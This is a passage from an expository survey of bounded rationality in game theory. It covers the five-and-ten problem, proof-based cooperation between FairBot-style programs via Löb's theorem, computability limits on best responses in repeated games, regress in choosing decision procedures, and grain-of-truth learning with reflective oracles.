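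The troll punishes the program's reasons instead of its actions, which may seem contrived. Abandoning the chicken rule would bring back the ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common. Demski's readers disagreed about whether the argument is unreasonable. In one reader's paraphrase, if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so my logic is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Demski compared this to a chess player who sees that sacrificing the queen forces checkmate in four moves, but decides against it because only bad players sacrifice their queen and a bad player would bungle the checkmate. He later conceded that a foolish-looking move can be a good reason to expect more foolish moves, but he still objects to circular cases, where a move looks foolish only because of the mistakes it is supposed to predict.

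Another reader located the error more precisely by distinguishing the observer's reasoning from the program's. Someone who sees the program start to cross is right to conclude that its logic is broken and to expect an explosion, but the program itself should consider only what crossing would cause when it decides. In the centipede game, player II is the observer and has good reason to treat "across" as evidence of a fault. Player I should not reject "across" on the ground that only a broken program would choose it.

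### Cooperation by proof

Löb's theorem can also make a good outcome self-fulfilling. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mihaly Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. It looks as if both searches will fail, and Andrew Critch reports that none of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got the answer right at first. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates".

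1. By the programs' definitions, □A → B and □B → A.
2. If the system can prove "A and B", it can prove each separately, so both programs cooperate. The system therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, it proves "A and B".

The two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and use somewhat different proof systems, unlike programs that cooperate only with exact copies. FairBot also cooperates with Oesterheld's simulating program. If FairBot can prove that this program is certain to cooperate, FairBot cooperates, and so the simulating program does too. Löb's theorem then applies again. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) is about such pairings.

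Two FairBots form a program equilibrium. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3, and a player who switches to a program that defects against FairBot gets 1. The argument for mutual cooperation depends on cooperation being the action that requires a proof, not on the payoffs. If two programs instead defect when they can prove that the other defects, and cooperate otherwise, the same three steps show that both defect.

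FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and gets 3, when it could get 4 by defecting. PrudentBot, from the same paper, cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against the unconditional cooperator. The second proof requires the assumption that arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a defector because there is no proof that the defector cooperates, and the absence of such a proof can't be shown in arithmetic without that assumption.

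The second condition is about a match that isn't being played. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this type needs such a condition to cooperate with FairBot and defect against the unconditional cooperator. Both opponents provably cooperate with it, so if its decision depends only on what it can prove about the opponent's action towards itself, it can't treat them differently. In this setting, at least, what an opponent would do in a situation that never arises affects the right choice.

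FairBot as described has no limit on the length of its proofs, so no computer could run it. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, removes this idealisation. Let □ₙ mean "provable in at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about a number k. Suppose the system proves, for all k, that

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

where f(k) is a length limit that grows fast enough with k (faster than its logarithm, if the system encodes proofs efficiently). Then there is a threshold above which the system proves p(k) for every k. Two FairBots that search proofs of up to k characters therefore cooperate if k is large enough and defect if it is too small. Critch extends this to pairs of different programs with different limits, provided that each cooperates on finding a proof that the other does and searches longer proofs when the other's code is longer.

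Raising the limit on proof length thus helps in one problem and hurts in the other. With a high limit, two FairBots cooperate, but the program that chooses between $5 and $10 finds the spurious proof that leads it to take $5. A low limit prevents that mistake but makes the FairBots defect.

According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), Duclaux and colleagues formalised proof-based cooperation in Lean 4, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, and automated the writing of proofs that pairs of programs cooperate. They also note that mutual defection remains a program equilibrium. Players may therefore not choose proof-based programs, even though these make cooperation possible.

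### Does the puzzle need an outside player?

Critch imagines two FairBots running on separate computers in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment. What one prints can't affect what the other prints, so it seems that the second FairBot should print "defect" and collect 4 instead of 3. Critch replies that no program can get this result, because FairBot defects against any program that defects against it. This reply considers replacing the second FairBot with a different program, whereas the argument for defecting imagines the same program printing "defect" by mistake.

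Game theorists usually avoid the difficulty as Tennenholtz does, by having a player outside the game choose the program. That player really could have submitted a different one. In the five-and-ten problem, the outside player compares a program that takes 5 with one that takes 10 and submits the second, and this comparison doesn't involve Löb's theorem.

Every real program has a programmer, who can judge it by how well it does. This is a good reason to regard the puzzle as an artefact of removing the outside player. A program can also adopt the programmer's point of view. Benson-Tilsen notes that if the payoff depends only on the action taken, the program could work out what *other* programs would get by taking each action. The premise "some program takes 10" is not contradictory, and the answers would be correct.

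Demski and Garrabrant reply that substituting a different program assumes most of the solution. It requires the world to be already divided into the program and everything else, and a program inside the world has to find that division for itself. In Newcomb's problem, the program runs twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. If the modeller substitutes another program only for the choice, taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more. If the modeller substitutes it for the prediction as well, taking only box B brings $1 million, while taking both brings $1,000. The answer therefore depends on where the modeller makes the substitution. Benson-Tilsen wanted to understand the case where no modeller does this for the program, and it has to recognise its own copies by reasoning.

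When the payoff depends on the code itself, asking which program does best is also slightly different from asking which action a given program should take. Barasz and colleagues observe that an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program, including its being one particular program. So knowing that some other program would do better doesn't tell this one which action to take. And if the outside player who chooses the program is a deterministic machine too, its choice is an output like any other, and the same difficulty arises for that choice.

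A theorist who wants to know which programs form an equilibrium needs only the outside player and can ignore the five-and-ten problem. The problem does matter to someone designing a program that chooses by reasoning about itself, because such a program has to evaluate its options from the inside. Demski and Garrabrant are puzzled that people take the $10 without difficulty, even when they are sure they will take it and think they would have to be blind to do otherwise, and that nobody has managed to write down how people do it. The two researchers are not worried that intelligent machines will take the smaller bill.

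## Checking whether the model is coherent

A modeller who settles all these questions one at a time may find that the answers do not fit together. A player's best response may lie outside the class of permitted machines, or its beliefs may assign zero probability to the opponent it faces. Someone also has to choose the machines, and the modeller needs a reason for studying these machines and these errors rather than others. Each of these problems arises in well-known models.

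### Is the best response a permitted machine?

In the machine game, a player facing a finite automaton has a best response that needs no more states than the opponent's machine. To find it, the player works out V(q), the most it can earn from the current round onwards when the opponent's machine is in state q:

V(q) = max over actions a of [u(a, f(q)) + δV(τ(q, a))],

where f(q) is the machine's action in state q and τ(q, a) is its next state if the player chooses a. Take a grim machine, with δ at 0.9. In its defecting state, V is 10. In its cooperative state, cooperating gives 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 and defecting gives 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13, so V is 30 and the player should cooperate.

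A computer can easily find a best response to a given finite automaton, but there may be no finite automaton that can do this for every opponent. An automaton has a fixed number of states, while the machines it would have to analyse can be of any size. In *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, John Nachbar and William Zame say that the decision problem is not "closed", because the players are automata but picking the right automaton may take a Turing machine. They proved that letting the players be Turing machines from the start does not close it. In a large class of discounted repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, some strategies that a Turing machine can carry out have no best response that a Turing machine can carry out.

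Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, use the same mathematical device for players who care about long-run averages, where the argument is easier to follow. Number all programs, and give each one its own number as input. Let A be the set of programs that then halt with output 0, and B the set of those that halt with any other output. The rest never halt. No program that always halts can separate A from B:

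1. Suppose a sorting program answers "cooperate" for every member of A and "defect" for every member of B. For other numbers it may give either answer.
2. Build a program that runs the sorter on its input, then outputs 1 if the answer is "cooperate" and 0 if it is "defect". This program has some number k.
3. If the sorter answers "cooperate" for k, program k outputs 1 when given its own number. It therefore belongs to B, and the answer should have been "defect".
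4. If the sorter answers "defect" for k, program k outputs 0. It therefore belongs to A, and the answer should have been "cooperate".

Player II can use this to test player I. It plays grim in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, except that rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are tests. In round 2^t, player I must cooperate if program t is in A and defect if it is in B. If program t never halts, either action is allowed. Player II does not need to know the right answer during the test, because it keeps running the programs in the background, a few more steps each round, and defects forever once one of them halts and shows that player I answered wrongly. A Turing machine can play this strategy.

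If player I passed every test, its average payoff would be 3, because the tests become so rare that they don't affect the average. A single wrong answer eventually brings the average down to 1. A best response must therefore pass every test, but no Turing machine can do this, because it would be the sorting program that cannot exist.

Unlike Rubinstein's contrarian, which gave up some of its own payoff to defeat player I, the tester gives up nothing. Dargaj and Simonsen show that the tester and a player I who passes every test form a Nash equilibrium. *Discounted Repeated Games Having Computable Strategies with No Computable Best Response* (2022) requires the tester to be part of a subgame perfect equilibrium, because a self-interested player would otherwise not use it. But player I's strategy in such an equilibrium is not a machine, so the equilibrium does not exist in a model where every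 player must be a machine. Other equilibria remain, such as a pair of grim machines, but a proof fails if it assumes that each permitted strategy has a permitted best response.

Dargaj and Simonsen prove that, with long-run averages, the problem arises in every repeated two-player game where some outcome gives a player more than the lowest payoff the opponent can hold it to with a fixed action. How much the problem matters depends on how players value the future. If δ is 0.9, the rounds after the hundredth carry about 0.003% of the total weight, so a machine that stores the right actions for the first hundred rounds falls short of the best response by at most about 0.0001 per round. With long-run averages, there is no such approximation. Fortnow and Whang found a fast program for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to which no Turing machine is even an approximate best response.

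A player may have no best response, however much computing power it has. To adapt another of Dargaj and Simonsen's examples, suppose player II defects until player I first cooperates, in round t, and afterwards cooperates except in every (t + 1)th round. Player I can then defect for the rest of the game and average (4t + 1)/(t + 1), which is 3.7 if it first cooperates in round 9 and 3.97 if it waits until round 99. Waiting one more round always raises the average, but never cooperating gives an average of only 1. There is no best response because the model assumes that players don't mind waiting.

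### Who chooses the machine?

Even if the class contains a best response, someone has to find it. Rubinstein admits that the player's problem in his machine game is in some sense harder than in the ordinary repeated game, because the player has to weigh the size of the machine as well as the payoff. The model limits the player's ability to carry out a strategy but not its ability to choose one. He does not find this peculiar, since people often make complicated calculations about what instructions to give to "lower level agents", who may be their own later selves, because those agents can follow only simple instructions.

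This defence is good when the model describes a company writing a procedure for its staff, or a programmer writing code for a small chip. It is much weaker if the machine is supposed to represent the limits of the player's own thinking.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, considers the harder case in which an agent also chooses its decision procedure. If the agent chooses its actions imperfectly because choosing well takes effort, it is odd to assume that it chooses the procedure perfectly. A modeller could let it choose among procedures for choosing procedures, but the same objection applies at that level and at every level above it.

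Lipman starts from the idea that an agent with limited rationality can know a fact without knowing everything that follows from it. In his example, an agent can take $100, or take a gamble that pays nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The number already determines the answer, but until the agent does the calculation it has to treat both answers as possible, even though one is logically impossible. Lipman allows such "impossible possible worlds", an idea he takes from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, and treats computation as a way of eliminating them.

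Suppose (with figures added here) that the agent gives the number a 40% chance of being prime. The gamble is then worth $120 on average. If the agent knew the answer before choosing, it would average $160, so a calculation that costs $10 is well worth it. But the agent may doubt that its calculator can handle 500 digits. If it thinks there is a one in five chance that the calculator can, trying adds only $8 on average, less than the $10 cost, and it should gamble without calculating. It could also buy a book about algorithms first, and it may be unsure how much the book would help.

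Each new way of resolving uncertainty is thus a new option with its own uncertainty. Let U(O) be the agent's uncertainty about a set of options O, and let D(U(O)) be the options it has for resolving that uncertainty, together with its original actions. The regress ends if there is a set for which

O = D(U(O)).

The finite levels are usually not enough, because a procedure that computes something about level 0, then about level 1, and so on, belongs to none of them. Lipman therefore continues the construction beyond the finite levels and proves that it eventually stops adding options. The proof requires a limit, which may be infinite, on how many aspects of its uncertainty the agent can explore with one computation. Without a limit, there would always be more procedures than the model of the agent's uncertainty could cover, for much the same reason that Rubinstein could not let players respond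 to one another in arbitrary ways.

The modeller has to work through these levels to describe all the agent's options, while the agent only has to take the option that looks best to it. Lipman argues that a modeller has to assume at least that the agent chooses this way, since nobody can predict behaviour based purely on whim.

So a modeller can consistently assume that a limited player uses the "optimal" procedure, if that means optimal as the player sees it. But the modeller must then specify the player's perceptions, which may be badly mistaken and which the theorem does not determine. The construction also leaves out off-path choices. Lipman notes that his procedures must not specify actions after histories they cannot produce, because one of the theorems behind the result would otherwise fail. This does not matter for a single decision-maker, but in a game the omitted instructions are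 the ones that deter opponents.

Philosophers have proposed other ways to stop the regress. Thorstad (2022), for instance, discusses it with other puzzles about limited reasoners in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*. A modeller can also avoid the regress by assuming that nobody chooses the machines, as Anderlini and Sabourian do, but must then explain how learning or evolution selects them.

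### Can beliefs include the actual opponent?

Kalai and Lehrer proved that players who update their beliefs end up close to equilibrium play if each player's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using.

The probability can be tiny. Suppose player I thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that player II always cooperates, and otherwise expects it to toss a coin in every round. After 20 rounds of cooperation the two hypotheses are about equally likely, and after 30 the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of constant cooperation. If player I had started with a probability of zero, no amount of cooperation would have raised it.

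Giving every player a grain of truth at once is much harder. Let P be the class of strategies that the players consider possible. Each player's best response to its beliefs about P must also belong to P, because otherwise the other players have ruled out the strategy it will use. Some small classes satisfy this condition. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, let P contain grim and, for each n, the strategy that plays grim until round n and then defects for good. Against these strategies a player only has to decide when to start defecting, so its best response is in P. But players who consider only these strategies ignore nearly everything else an opponent might do.

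With larger classes, prediction and optimisation can conflict, as Nachbar pointed out in 1997. In matching pennies, suppose player I wins if the coins match. Player I expects player II to show the side it has shown more often, or heads if there is a tie, and shows that side too. Player II can do the same calculation, show the other side and win every round. Any prediction rule that a machine can calculate has this weakness, since another machine can calculate the prediction and do the opposite. To learn to predict every strategy that a Turing machine can carry out, a player would need beliefs that no Turing machine can calculate. Its best response to those beliefs may also be beyond Turing machines, and so outside the class that its opponents consider.

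Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way round this in 2015. Their reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?" M may toss coins and may consult the same oracle. If M is certain to halt, the rules are as follows:

- if the probability is above p, the oracle answers yes;
- if it is below p, the oracle answers no;
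- if it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probabilities.

A program can query an oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any oracle that always gave the same answer to this query would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules let the oracle randomise in that case. Fallenstein and her colleagues proved that an oracle can follow these rules for all programs at once.

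In matching pennies, player I can ask whether player II's program shows heads with probability above 1/2, and show heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. Player II asks the same question about player I and does the reverse. If player II's probability of heads were above 1/2, player I would always show heads, so player II would always show tails. If it were below 1/2, player I would always show tails, so player II would always show heads. Both cases are contradictory, and the same reasoning applies to player I, so both probabilities must be 1/2. This is the Nash equilibrium, although neither program contains an instruction to toss a coin.

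Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein applied reflective oracles to the grain of truth problem in 2016. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, say in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the earlier paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem, and they supply a solution. Their class of strategies contains every strategy that a Turing machine can carry out, together with best responses to every reasonable set of beliefs about the class. When players with such beliefs repeat a known game forever, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Players who don't know the game can still converge by using Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again.

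These strategies are limit-computable. An ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that converges on what the strategy prescribes, but it can't compute how close its current guess is. A real player has to act before the series has converged, so it can only approximate the theory.

The players must also all use the same oracle, and there can be more than one. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players choose a with some oracles and b with others, so assuming a shared oracle amounts to assuming that the players have already agreed on an equilibrium. They converge to a Nash equilibrium, so even a grain of truth doesn't determine what they would do off the equilibrium path.

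A player's beliefs about itself can cause trouble too. Wyeth and colleagues use their oracle to construct a player that predicts its own behaviour without contradiction. Dekel and Gul discuss a paradox of Bonanno's, from 1991, that shows how a simpler model can go wrong. An agent must choose either a, which pays 100, or b, which pays nothing. The modeller assumes that the agent never takes an option if the other would pay more, and reads "if" in its logical sense:

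1. Since a pays more than b, the agent does not choose b.
2. "If the agent chooses b, it gets 1,000" is therefore true, because its premise is false.
3. Since 1,000 is more than 100, the agent does not choose a either.

The program in the five-and-ten problem made a bad choice for a similar reason, but here the assumptions contradict one another. Dekel and Gul's remedy, which they apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, is to drop any assumption about the agent's own behaviour when the agent considers departing from it. That removes Bonanno's contradiction, but the modeller still has to specify what replaces the dropped assumption, and theorists disagree about this in the centipede game.

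### Why these machines and these errors?

A model can be consistent and still describe machines or errors that nobody has reason to expect. Binmore hoped that explicit models of how machines think and adapt would show which equilibrium concept suits which environment.

Dekel expected the old disagreements about reasonable beliefs to return as disagreements about reasonable dynamics. The results of evolutionary models can depend on whether time is continuous or on how mutations arise, and he asked what form a mutation takes in an economy. He was particularly doubtful about work, by Binmore and Samuelson and by Fudenberg and Maskin, that derives efficient outcomes from evolution among automata in endlessly repeated games without discounting. An endless game may fairly describe how players see a long one, but players reproduce according to the payoffs they actually receive, and it is unclear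 when they would reproduce if the game never ends.

Dekel saw some advantages in automata. Because they come from computer science, game theorists are less likely to have picked them for the results they produce. They are also easy to compare with other kinds of machine. He conjectured that results which hold under many different changes to the players' payoffs will also hold under many different changes to their reasoning, and vice versa. Several of the results about errors would fail either test. The limit in the centipede depends on the ratio of slips to faulty programs, and Evans and Thomas showed that the efficiency theorem for computable trembles fails when a few more machines are allowed.

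Herbert Simon, who pioneered the study of bounded rationality in the 1950s, raised a more basic objection after reading a draft of Rubinstein's book. He wrote to Rubinstein that "facts do not come from the armchair, but from careful observation and experimentation". Simon had arrived at the idea of bounded rationality by observing how Milwaukee's city government drew up its budget. He thought Rubinstein had ignored decades of work in psychology and artificial intelligence, including computer programs that reproduce in detail how people solve problems. In his view, economists had enough models and needed evidence about which ones were worth building.

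Rubinstein replied that economic theory can predict behaviour, advise people, train economists' intuitions or clarify how concepts are connected. Simon had the first two purposes in mind, while Rubinstein was interested in the last. He compared his models to those of logicians, who don't claim to predict how people use the word "true". He was interested in Simon's idea of satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough, because it sounds like a sensible part of decision-making, whether or not anyone has shown that it is common. But he agreed that departures from full rationality need some basis in observation, because so many are possible.

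This reply works for a theorem such as the one about unused states, which holds whether or not anyone actually tries to save memory. It doesn't work for explanations of what people do. Rubinstein himself sometimes judges these by casual observation, as when he doubts Neyman's account of cooperation, and Simon could fairly have asked how he knew. That question is easier to answer when the players are programs, because an engineer can run them, damage them in specific ways and record what they do next.

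### Five models compared

The table applies the four checks to models from earlier sections. Several models pass the third check only because they assume equilibrium, in which each player already knows what the others do. Wyeth and colleagues call this a trivial solution to the grain of truth problem because it need not involve learning.

| Model | Is there a best response in the class? | Who chooses the machine? | Do beliefs include the actual opponent? | Which choice of machines or errors does the result depend on? |
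|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly automata | Yes, with no more states than the opponent's machine | A player with unlimited ability to calculate | Yes, by assumption | Charging for states but not for transitions |
| Code-reading machines | Yes, against any one deterministic program; in some games, no single program gives the best action against all of them | A player outside the game, who can't replace the program later | Yes, because the program reads the opponent's code, though it may be unable to predict the action | Whether programs with different code can recognise each other as cooperative |
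| Computable trembles | Not for every strategy, though equilibria exist | Nobody; learning or evolution, which the model leaves out | Yes, by assumption, with a small probability of other machines | Which faulty machines the modeller admits |
| Costly Turing machines | Yes, if there are finitely many machines, but there may be no equilibrium | A player who already knows how each machine's complexity affects its payoff | Yes, by assumption | The computation costs, which can make any computable strategy optimal |
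| Proof-searching programs | Yes for two FairBots, but a program that chooses by proof may take $5 instead of $10 | A programmer, or the program itself as it runs | Only as far as the program can prove what the opponent does | How long the proofs may be and the order of the search |
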